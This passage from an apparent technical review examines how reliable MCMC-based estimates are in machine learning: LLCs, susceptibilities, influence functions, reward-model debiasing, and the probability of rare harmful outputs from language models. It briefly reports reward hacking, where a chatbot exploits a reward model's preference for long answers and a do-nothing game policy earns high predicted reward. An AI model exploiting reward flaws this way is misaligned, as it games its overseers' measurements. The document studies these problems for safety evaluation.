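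In the MNIST networks, batch noise made up 55 percent of the raw variance at epoch 1, 77.5 percent at epoch 40 and 59 percent at epoch 100. These percentages depend on the settings; at epoch 40, the share ranged from 88 percent with the tightest localization to 62.5 percent with the loosest. For networks this small, a simpler solution is to measure the loss on all 60,000 MNIST training images, which removes the batch noise entirely. This would have taken fewer than twice as many evaluations as the 32,768 that Cai used at each setting (512 batches of 64 images).

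The correction accounts only for noise in the recorded loss, not for errors in where the chain went. Step-size bias affects the variance more than the mean. At εa = 1, a quadratic direction contributes 0.89 to the variance estimate instead of 0.5. A slope also affects the variance estimate. For the linear loss above, it is +52 and the ordinary estimate is −52, while the correct contribution is zero.

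### Are relative changes enough?

Researchers, including Cullen and colleagues, often respond to these problems by interpreting only differences between estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that many applications need nothing more. This approach is sound when the error is about the same for everything being compared. If every estimate is 30 percent too low, for example, the ranking is still correct. The benchmark gives this approach some support, since the adaptive samplers ranked networks correctly before their values were accurate.

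A comparison of LLC estimates has to use the same target and settings throughout. For example, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proposes using one fixed version of a loss to estimate the LLCs of models trained on different versions. By contrast, the settings listed in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) change from one experiment to the next. The step size ranges from 0.0005 to 0.003, the number of steps from 400 to 2,000, and γ is either 1 or 5. Comparisons within one of these experiments may be sound, but a difference in estimates between two experiments could come from the settings.

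Even when the chains have converged, the error in the LLC estimate can change while the sampler's settings stay fixed. Suppose 100 directions become ten times steeper during training, so that εa rises from 0.1 to 1. Their true contribution to the LLC remains 50, but the estimate rises from 51 to 67. Degeneracy can also change the error. In the small linear networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic solutions and too low at special ones, while RMSPropSGLD's were too high at generic solutions and roughly right at special ones. Both samplers would therefore exaggerate the fall in the LLC if a network moved from a generic solution to a special one, so their agreement on the size of the fall would be weak evidence that it was right.

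Cai's MNIST experiment shows that even the direction of a change can be unreliable. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the same chains gave these average changes:

| Estimate | Change from epoch 40 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Mean loss, relative to the checkpoint | +121 |
| Mean loss, relative to the lowest loss on the chain | −26 |
| Mean loss, relative to a low loss from the end of training | −412 |
| Raw variance | −242 |
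| Variance corrected for batch noise | +48 |

The raw variance fell while the corrected variance rose, because the batch noise fell faster than the real variation rose. Each change had the same sign in all five networks, so training more networks would not have resolved the disagreement.

The rise in the corrected variance is fairly robust to localization. Cai repeated the measurement on the five networks at four localization strengths and found a rise in 19 of the 20 combinations. But this rise is not good evidence that the LLC rose. When Cai subtracted the part of each loss predicted by the slope at the checkpoint, the average change at the main setting became −65, with a standard deviation of 119 across the five networks, and only two networks still showed a rise.

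## Are covariances from the same chains harder to trust?

The estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) uses one number from each draw, the loss. The same program can also record the loss on each of thousands of examples and compute which losses rise and fall together. These covariances predict how the network would respond to a change in its training data. They are usually harder to estimate than an average loss, and a clean loss trace is weak evidence that they are right.

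### What the covariances predict

Suppose we move a small fraction η of the training weight onto one example z. Write ℓ_z for the loss on z and L for the average loss. The change multiplies the localized posterior by exp(−nβη(ℓ_z − L)), so weight settings with an unusually high loss on z become less probable. If some other quantity φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. To first order,

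change in E[φ] = −nβη × Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

The susceptibility of φ to z is this change divided by nβη:

χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

The covariance is taken under the original posterior, so one set of chains predicts the effect of reweighting every example, without any retraining. The Bayesian influence function is almost the same quantity, but it adds weight to z without taking any from the other examples:

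BIF(z, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_z, φ)

If φ is the loss on a test question, a negative value means that more weight on z should lower that loss.

Susceptibilities are mainly used to find structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. For each of 32 components, φ was the rise in loss when only that component's weights moved away from their trained values. This gave each of 780,000 tokens a list of 32 susceptibilities, and tokens with similar lists formed 510 clusters. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fell into different clusters.

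Influence functions trace behaviour to training data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find the training images that most affect a classifier's answer. In a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the paper also reports strong correlations between the losses on words and on their translations, such as "She" and "elle".

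### Slow directions can reverse the sign

Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the local influence function is a classical influence function with a damping term. When the directions in weight space are independent, the covariance between the losses on z and on a question q is roughly

Cov(ℓ_z, ℓ_q) ≈ Σ aᵢbᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in direction i and hᵢ is the curvature of the average loss. Each term can be positive or negative. In a network whose predicted probabilities match the data, the squared slope for a typical example is about equal to the curvature. Steep and shallow directions then contribute terms of similar size (ignoring the penalty).

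The earlier network has 100 steep directions, which settle in 10 steps, and 100 shallow ones, which need 100,000. Suppose the steep directions contribute +3 to a covariance and the shallow ones −5, so the true value is −2. Draws taken at step 1,000 include the whole steep contribution but only 1 percent of the shallow one, so the estimate would be +2.95 even with thousands of chains. A short chain normally makes the LLC too low, but it can give a covariance the wrong sign. A user relying on that sign would add training examples that should be removed.

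Covariances also need longer chains after burn-in. Even if a chain has fully converged, a covariance computed within a short stretch is biased, whereas an average is noisy but unbiased. The covariance leaves out slow fluctuations that barely change during the stretch. If a fluctuation loses its correlation over about 2,000 steps, a stretch of 200 steps captures only about 3 percent of its variance. Every chain has the same shortfall, so agreement between chains does not reveal it.

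Computing the covariance from all the chains' pooled draws restores the slow part, because the chains differ in it. But with four chains, this part of the estimate depends on only four pairs of chain means. For four pairs of unrelated Gaussian values, the sample correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If half the pooled variance of each loss comes from differences between chains, two unrelated losses can easily have a pooled correlation of 0.3 or −0.3.

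### Correlations that come from drift

Two losses that are both still changing will appear to be related. Suppose their fluctuations are independent with a standard deviation of 1, but both losses rise steadily by 2 during the recording. Their correlation is then 0.25, which with 400 independent draws would be five standard errors from zero. All the chains start at the trained weights, where the loss is low, so the drift tends to have the same direction in every chain, and averaging over chains does not remove it. Subtracting L, as a susceptibility does, removes only the part of the drift that all the examples share equally.

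Flat directions cause a similar problem without any consistent trend. A chain moves along them in a random walk, and two independent random walks usually look correlated. Their correlation over a single run has a typical size of about 0.49, and longer runs don't reduce it. Averaging the correlations from four chains reduces it to about 0.25. The trace of the total loss may not show either problem, because steep directions can dominate its fluctuations while the losses on individual tokens depend on the slow directions.

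### The largest of 10,000 correlations

The effective sample size (ESS) of the loss does not give the number of effective draws for a covariance. That number depends on how quickly the product of the two fluctuations decorrelates. For two unrelated Gaussian records of length T, with autocorrelations ρₜ and rₜ, it is

T / (1 + 2(ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂r₂ + ρ₃r₃ + …))

If φ and ℓ_z each have a correlation of 0.95 from one draw to the next, 1,000 draws give about as much information about their covariance as 51 independent draws, compared with 26 for estimating either average. If one of them decorrelates immediately, all 1,000 draws are effectively independent for estimating the covariance. For records whose loss depends on the same slow direction as φ, the effective number of draws can be far below the ESS of the total loss. The simplest remedy is to compute R-hat and ESS for the product (φ − φ̄)(ℓ_z − ℓ̄_z),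 or to compare the covariances from separate chains.

With 50 effective draws, a correlation between unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 0.14. That might be acceptable for one token chosen in advance, but researchers often correlate a component with every token and then look at the highest values. Among 10,000 unrelated tokens, about 340 will have a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction by chance, and the largest will be about 0.5. With 780,000 unrelated tokens, the largest will be about 0.6.

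Real token losses are not independent, which makes chance findings more persuasive. If the losses on closing brackets rise and fall together and one happens to correlate with an attention head, most of the others will too. The list of top tokens then looks like a discovery about brackets. The tokens do belong together, but their connection to that head may be noise.

Choosing the top tokens from half of the chains and measuring their correlations again on the other half exposes most chance correlations, which should fall towards zero. Correlations caused by a drift common to all the chains would appear in both halves, so this test would miss them.

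### What the studies checked

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) chose their sampler settings mainly by looking at loss traces. They rejected any setting whose traces had large spikes, did not level off or were strongly autocorrelated, and any setting whose chains levelled off at different values. The last rule is an informal version of R-hat for the loss. None of the rules uses the susceptibility itself, which prevents the researchers from choosing settings that give the answer they hoped for.

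One of their networks predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles. They ran 16 chains of 2,000 steps on it and kept the last 200 steps of each. The susceptibility of the attention heads' loss to the total collision force was positive early in training and turned negative just as the network learned to predict collisions, while the susceptibility of the whole network's loss stayed flat. They averaged the estimates over chains and took the standard error from the differences between chains. This measures sampling noise well, but it cannot detect the part of the covariance that all 16 windows miss because they are too short to capture slow fluctuations. They did not systematically test other sampler settings.

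Hitchcock and colleagues' other network has about 15 million weights and generates grids of occupied and empty sites in which a path of occupied sites connects the bottom to the top. They ran 12 chains on it and kept 512 draws from each. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make the rule about paths easier to learn. When they retrained the network on different mixtures, it learned the rule faster from sparse grids and more slowly from dense ones. This is a real test, but the prediction was only a direction, which a guess would get right half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the susceptibility values are accurate. They also note that trying many alternatives to collision force on the same draws takes little computation. However, each alternative is another chance to find a pattern in noise.

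Gordon and colleagues ran four chains of 100 draws for every model, from 14 million to 1.4 billion weights, with 55 to 200 steps between draws. They mainly checked the clusters rather than the chains. About half of the 510 clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's internal activity into separate features. The clusters from the smallest model also stayed together when they recomputed the susceptibilities in larger models.

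These checks support the clusters more than the individual susceptibilities. If every change of weights affects the losses on two tokens in the same way, the tokens get identical lists of susceptibilities from any set of draws, however badly the chains have mixed. Tokens of the same kind can therefore cluster together even if the values for particular attention heads are wrong.

In a control experiment, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, so that the loss had no influence on the samples and the chains drew Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They still found 288 clusters. The real posterior produced more clusters, which were larger and more varied, and only the real posterior separated opening from closing quotation marks. The loss landscape therefore contributed to the clustering, but the control doesn't show whether the chains had explored it fully.

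### Testing influence by retraining

An influence score predicts what would happen if the training data changed, so researchers can check it by changing the data. Kreer and colleagues did this by retraining a small CIFAR-10 image classifier on many random subsets of its training data and measuring how well the influence scores predicted the resulting losses on test images. Their scores did about as well as those from EK-FAC, a leading method that approximates the curvature of the loss layer by layer, and clearly better than those from two methods that need less compute. They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

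On a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the sampled influence functions did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to language models being harder to sample from. Retraining larger models would have taken too much compute, so for those they compared computing requirements and individual examples instead. The best evidence therefore comes from the kind of network that is easiest to sample.

The retraining score is a correlation, so it does not change if every estimated influence is too small by the same factor. It can also be fairly high when many individual estimates are wrong. Suppose half the variance of the estimated influences is noise and the true effects of the examples are additive. The predictions for random subsets would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the true effects, but about a quarter of the examples would have an estimated influence with the wrong sign. That could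 be good enough for filtering a dataset, but not for attributing a behaviour to a particular document.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They choose a change they want in the network and solve for the change in training data that should produce it. Let χ be the matrix of susceptibilities, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each kind of data, and let dμ be the desired change in the measured quantities. The smallest change in the data that should achieve it is

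dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that are not square. In a language model with 3 million weights, they used this to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit, which continues patterns seen earlier in the text. In a bracket-matching task that two different algorithms solve perfectly on the training data, they changed how often networks learned each one.

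Inverting the matrix χ magnifies sampling errors. The matrix couples certain patterns in the data to certain combinations of measured quantities, and its pseudo-inverse divides by the strength of each coupling. Suppose one coupling has strength 10, another has strength 0.1, and each has a sampling error of 0.05. The error is only 0.5 percent of the strong coupling but 50 percent of the weak one, and the pseudo-inverse gives the weak one a multiplier 100 times as large. A request that depends on weak couplings can therefore produce a large change in the data that is mostly noise.

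### Debiasing a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) has since applied patterning to a practical safety problem. A reward model scores possible answers so that a chatbot can be trained to give better ones. Many reward models prefer long or heavily formatted answers, and a chatbot trained on their scores can exploit that preference. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to remove this bias from a reward model with 9 billion weights, trained on about 75,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

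They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of questions with correct and incorrect answers in several styles. On its Easy split the correct answer has the longer or more formatted style, on the Normal split the styles match, and on the Hard split the incorrect answer has the richer style. The three measured quantities were the losses on these splits. Wang and colleagues sampled around the trained model with four chains of 100 draws, 30 steps apart, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours together with the loss evaluations. They then asked for a higher loss on Easy questions and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones, and gave training pair j the weight

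ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ† dμ)ⱼ

with α setting the strength of the change. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Finally, they retrained the model from its original starting point on the reweighted data.

| Accuracy (percent, mean of five runs) | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
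| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17 with little loss of overall accuracy. The weights did more than penalise length. In a single run, a simple length-based rule raised Hard accuracy to 72.0 percent, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3 percent and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. However, that rule was not tuned, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the patterning target and its strength after trying several and consulting both benchmarks.

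One serious side effect was that the new model often preferred a refusal to a helpful answer when a harmless question sounded dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy versions of these questions in RM-Bench, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter of the weights were negative. Resetting all of these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and kept the improvement on Hard questions.

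### What the improvement says about the sampler

Wang and colleagues say that the relation between their samples and the intended posterior is "not under good theoretical control", and they report no R-hat, ESS or trace plots. Slow mixing may not be the main concern, because their localizing penalty was so strong (γ = 50,000) that the chain settles along a flat direction in about 20 steps at the largest step size their settings allow.

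Because the penalty is strong, the loss has much effect on the samples only in directions where its curvature is not far below γ/(nβ), which is about 170 at nβ = 300. If the curvature is far below that in nearly all directions, the samples are close to Gaussian noise, and the leading term of each covariance is the product of two gradients divided by γ. That gradient comparison is one of the methods that use less compute and did worse in the CIFAR-10 retraining test. The loss can still matter at such settings, since the ratio was 100 in the Pythia-14M study, where the Gaussian control gave clearly different results. Running the same control on the reward model would show whether the extra compute for sampling was necessary.

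Readers can also use the published numbers to check the recorded losses. If the program measures every loss exactly, the susceptibilities in each row of the matrix must average to zero over the training set, whatever draws the chains produced. In a second version of the experiment, with 15 measured quantities, the row averages ranged from −0.027 to +0.013. For comparison, the largest average for a subset of pairs designed to counter style bias was 0.076 in absolute value. Wang and colleagues explain that they estimated the losses from small batches. The offset is the same for every pair in a row, so it does not change the pairs' order for any one measured quantity, but it does enter the inversion. The average weight should have been 1 but was 0.97 in the first version and 0.82 in the second, and Wang and colleagues rescaled the training loss to compensate.

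The improvement on Hard questions is good evidence that the weights contained useful information, because random weights would be very unlikely to produce it. It is much weaker evidence that the individual covariances are accurate. Retraining combines about 75,000 weights, so independent errors in them would largely cancel while the useful parts added up, and even very noisy weights could reduce the bias. Errors shared by a class of similar pairs would not cancel, and all the estimates come from the same 400 draws.

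The experiment with the 2,112 pairs has a similar limit. It shows that the pairs' weights caused much of the damage, but it would have shown the same if those weights had come from a rule of thumb instead of a posterior. Without any new sampling, the same weights also raised Hard accuracy in other models, by 16.0 points in a model of the same family with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family. Reusing the weights saves computation, but these gains also suggest that much of the useful information concerned the training pairs themselves and did not depend on an accurate sample around one particular set of model parameters.

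## Can sampling miss the rare failures that matter for safety?

Safety researchers sometimes want to know how often a model will produce a certain harmful output, or how often small disturbances will make an image classifier fail. Such a probability is also an average. If each sampled input scores 1 when it causes a failure and 0 otherwise, the mean score estimates the probability. The sampler usually moves through inputs while the network's weights stay fixed.

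The failure probability p is hard to estimate when failures are rare, because a tiny part of the input space determines its value. With n independent draws, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10 percent for p = 10⁻⁶ takes 100 million draws. If n independent draws contain no failures, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This bound doesn't hold in general for a Markov chain, because all its draws may come from a region without failures. The failure indicator is then zero for every draw, and its R-hat is 0/0. Diagnostics for another quantity, such as the loss, may still show no problem. The false-positive theorem in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* concerns this situation.

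### Two clusters of failures

A chain that finds only some of the failures can be more misleading than one that finds none. Suppose the messages that cause a harmful output form two clusters. Cluster A has probability 10⁻⁶ and consists of extremely hostile messages. Cluster B has probability 10⁻⁴ and consists of messages with two particular words in particular positions. Each word appears in its position in 1 percent of messages, and neither has any effect without the other.

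Samplers used to find failures usually follow a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing. They can reach cluster A by making a message more hostile one word at a time, but no such gradual path leads to cluster B. If four chains sample everything correctly except cluster B, which they never enter, all four give an estimated risk of about 10⁻⁶, while the true risk is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. For a service that receives a million such messages a day, the estimate implies about one harmful output a day, when the true average is 101.

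R-hat would be close to 1 and the ESS could be very large, because the chains move freely between ordinary messages and cluster A. Running them longer would mostly narrow the error bars around the wrong value. In this example, 30,000 ordinary random messages would probably expose the mistake, since a sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one message from cluster B. If both clusters were a million times rarer, no random sample of practical size would help.

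### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method that physicists had used since 1951 to study particles passing through barriers. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. The researcher chooses a distribution of inputs, such as uniform noise around an image, and a score that is zero or more when the network fails. With the settings for their first experiment, the program then does the following:

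1. It draws 10,000 random inputs and computes their scores.
2. It keeps the top 10 percent. The lowest score among them becomes the new level.
3. It copies the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. It moves each copy through 1,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps, rejecting any move to a score below the level.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round, so a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ takes six rounds with a surviving fraction of 0.1. A failure ten times rarer takes one more round, or about 10 million more evaluations of the network, whereas plain random sampling would need ten times as many evaluations. If the network cannot fail, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and returns an estimate of zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

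Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown which of 500 properties the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 violable properties and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The two methods were also run on image classifiers, including one with about 2 million weights, and their estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. For the rarest failures, there was no other estimate to compare with splitting's. In a later experiment, the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

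The method is unbiased if the sampling at each level is perfect, but real chains mix imperfectly. Webb and colleagues found that running more Metropolis–Hastings steps improved the estimates, and that keeping more than 10 percent of the samples at each level introduced some bias.

Even an unbiased estimate can be wrong in nearly every run. The two-cluster example shows this if we use 300 inputs, as Webb and colleagues did for their largest network, instead of 10,000, and if low-scoring inputs surround cluster B so that no chain can move into it. In 97 percent of runs, none of the 300 initial inputs is in cluster B, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁶. In the other 3 percent, copies of the one input in cluster B take over the population, and the estimate is about 1/300, more than 30 times too high. These errors cancel on average. But Webb and colleagues based their error bars on 30 runs, and there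 is a 41 percent chance that 30 such runs would all miss cluster B and give about the same wrong estimate.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss violations in very small regions. They consider it better suited to inputs that arise by chance than to inputs chosen by an adversary searching for the closest failure.

### Walking through prompts

This form of splitting relies on small changes to continuous inputs such as pixels. Text is discrete, so Wu and Hilton (2024) used importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. This technique draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each draw to correct for the change in distribution.

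"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studied three small transformers with one, two and four layers. A failure meant that a chosen target token became the model's top prediction for the next token. Each input used one of eight kinds of text, such as Spanish words or Python code, and its tokens were drawn independently. To learn the true probabilities of failure, the study ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimators could make only roughly 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events.

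Let p(x) be the original probability of input x and s(x) the model's logit for the target token, the raw score that it compares between tokens. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling walks through the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/T)

where the temperature T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. At each step the program picks one position in the text and uses the gradient of the score to propose a replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton ran 32 independent walks, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048. Their estimate is

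(sum of e^(−s/T) over draws that produce the target) / (sum of e^(−s/T) over all draws)

This formula's estimate can be too low or too high. If the walks miss a cluster of inputs that produce the target, the estimate is usually too low. If they get stuck among inputs that produce it, the numerator equals the denominator and the estimate is 1. Ordinary inputs have low scores and therefore large weights. With T = 1, an input whose score is 10 lower than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so missing a few visits to ordinary inputs can make the estimate much too high.

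Wu and Hilton compared this method with a simpler form of importance sampling that chooses each token independently, and with quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). QLD splits the network's final internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It doesn't have to find an input that causes the failure. The table gives the average loss for each method, where lower is better:

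| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

A loss of 1.48 corresponds to reporting a probability 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. Walking through prompts did best on the largest model, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The comparison overstates the accuracy of all the methods, though. Many estimates were exactly zero, which would make this loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted the outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown when assessing a new risk.

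Wu and Hilton report no R-hat or ESS for the walks. Since the walks started from different random inputs, R-hat for the target's logit could have revealed walks stuck in different places, but not a cluster of inputs that all 32 walks missed. They say that importance sampling will probably fail to give a positive estimate when the triggering inputs are hard to find. Their extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

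### Newer estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, combined these two lines of work by running multilevel splitting on a language model's final activations instead of its text. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and scored each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. At each level, they used MALA to move the surviving activations.

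On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, both forms of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the other. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, because its errors tended to be overestimates.

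According to Parulekar and Liu, some of splitting's worst underestimates occurred because the tails of the fitted distribution did not match those of the real activations, rather than because the sampler mixed poorly. R-hat cannot detect this error because it is in the target distribution. The sampler may also count activations that no real text produces.

These methods look for inputs that cause a failure in a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they can also give rare harmful answers to a single question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled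 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions.

To estimate such risks with fewer samples, they add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample answers from this altered model and have another model judge whether each is harmful. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

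The method uses no Markov chain, but it can still miss a cluster. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and a second kind with probability 10⁻⁴, while the altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second only once in 100,000 answers. About 99 percent of runs with 1,000 samples from the altered model will contain no answers of the second kind. Those runs will give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, roughly 100 times too low, with an apparent error of only 3 percent. Ordinary sampling can catch some mistakes of this size, but Angell and colleagues list an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question, which is far too small to check with their 10,000 ordinary samples.

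Their experiment with reworded questions shows how easily a test can miss a high-risk region. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one of 25 rewordings it was 19 percent. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the risk when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

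Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30 percent of the reworded questions to predict the worst risks among the other 70 percent. They built on a 2025 forecasting method by Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the most dangerous questions in a test set. The predictions were good, but Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both parts. Predicting the risk from an entirely new kind of question would be harder.

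MCMC can also sample whole answers. Angell and colleagues describe concurrent work by Dorman and colleagues that does this, though its experiments measured the readability of children's stories rather than harmful behaviour.

*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) also uses splitting, but on a Bayesian posterior rather than on inputs, to find causal models with extreme effects that an ordinary posterior sampler would rarely draw.

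### A pessimistic bound from sampled rewards

A posterior sample can also support a safety decision about an AI agent whose goals are uncertain. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, inferred what a demonstrator wanted from a ranking of 12 recorded games. Their reward for a game state is w · φ(state), where φ is a list of 64 features computed by a neural network and w is a list of weights. If game j ranks above game i, the likelihood contains the factor

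e^(w · Φⱼ) / (e^(w · Φᵢ) + e^(w · Φⱼ))

where Φ is the sum of the features over a whole game. MCMC samples many possible values of w. To assess a policy (a rule for choosing actions), the program calculates its expected total reward under every sampled w, sorts the results and reports the 5th percentile. If the assumptions hold, the policy's true value is above this bound with 95 percent probability.

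In the Atari game Beam Rider, the 5th percentile of predicted reward exposed a policy that did nothing. The policy survived until the emulator timed out and had the highest average predicted reward, 102.5, although its real score was zero. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best ordinary policy. This lower bound was less helpful in Breakout, where it was 1.0 for the policy that did nothing and −370 for an excellent policy. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from each of these two policies, the bound fell to −13.5 for the first and rose to 289 for the second. More sampling would not have supplied this information about what the demonstrator wanted.

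A missed mode can make such a bound far too optimistic. Suppose 90 percent of the posterior consists of rewards under which a policy is worth about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and under the other 10 percent the policy is worth about −1,000. The correct 5th percentile is then about −1,000, but chains that sample only the larger mode all give 42. If the bad mode held only 4 percent of the posterior, the correct 5th percentile would be 38, so missing the mode would hardly change the bound. But even with perfect sampling, the bound would not reflect the 4 percent chance of disaster.

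Brown and colleagues made missed modes less likely by freezing the network and sampling only w, the 64 weights in its last layer. With the hidden units fixed, the posterior has no symmetric copies. The log-likelihood is also concave in w, which rules out separate peaks if w can take any value. They restrict w to length 1, which weakens this guarantee, but the weights that agree with the entire ranking still have no separate peaks among them. Sampling is also fast because the program computes each game's features only once. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

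Freezing the network leaves out any uncertainty about the features. If the 64 features do not represent something the demonstrator cares about, no sampled reward can include it, however well the chain mixes. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the chain mixes rapidly. They describe a single chain of 200,000 steps from a random start, so there is no second chain to compare it with.

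### Likely errors and what would reveal them

The table gives the most likely direction of error for each estimate and the chance of noticing it.

| Estimate | Likely error | Would R-hat, ESS or a trace plot reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-output probability from walks through prompts | Too low if all walks miss a cluster; too high if they rarely visit ordinary inputs | R-hat and traces can if walks settle in different places; ESS cannot reveal a cluster that all walks miss |
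| Failure probability from splitting | Usually too low, occasionally much too high | Not for a cluster that the whole population misses; repeated runs help only if one of them finds it |
| Rare-output probability from fitted activations | Either direction, depending on the fitted tails | No |
| Harmful-answer probability from an altered model | Usually too low if the altered model rarely gives one kind of harmful answer | There is no chain to check; a few very large weights are a warning, but only if they appear |
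| Pessimistic bound from sampled rewards | Too optimistic if chains miss rewards under which the policy does badly | R-hat and traces can if chains settle in different modes; ESS cannot if all miss the same one |

None of the studies discussed here documents a real safety decision that went wrong because a sampler missed a region. They tested their methods on benchmarks, games and relatively small models, and none reports that anyone used the estimates to approve a system. Such a mistake could also be hard to recognise afterwards. If a system estimated to fail on one input in a million fails once, that could be bad luck, and only a record of how many inputs it had handled would show whether the estimate was wrong.

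## What stronger evidence can support a sampled estimate?

Most of the errors described so far are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer. One remedy is to run the same sampler on a problem with a known answer. Other methods compare the draws with the formula for the target, or help the chains reach regions they would otherwise miss. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models far smaller than a modern language model.

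### Planting the answer

Suppose we draw a set of weights from the prior, call it the teacher, and use it to generate noisy labels for some inputs. By Bayes' rule,

p(weights) × p(data | weights) = p(data) × p(weights | data)

The left side describes how we made the pair, and the right side describes choosing the data first and then drawing the weights from the posterior. Both procedures give the same distribution, so the teacher is an exact draw from the posterior, and we got it without running a Markov chain.

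Piccioli and colleagues turn this into a test by starting one chain at the teacher and another wherever a researcher would normally start. They follow some quantity, such as the error on test data, until the two chains agree on it. The time this takes is a lower bound on the burn-in, since other quantities may take longer.

One experiment used a network with 50 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU units and 2,084 training examples. For a chain that started with every weight at zero, the checks indicated convergence at very different times. The average gradient of the log posterior, which should be zero at convergence, was already fluctuating around zero at step 20. R-hat between this chain and the teacher's chain approached 1 after about 60,000 steps, and their test errors merged after about 100,000. Two chains with random starts got stuck at a test error of about 0.001 and never reached the teacher's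 level, yet the R-hat between them fell close to 1.

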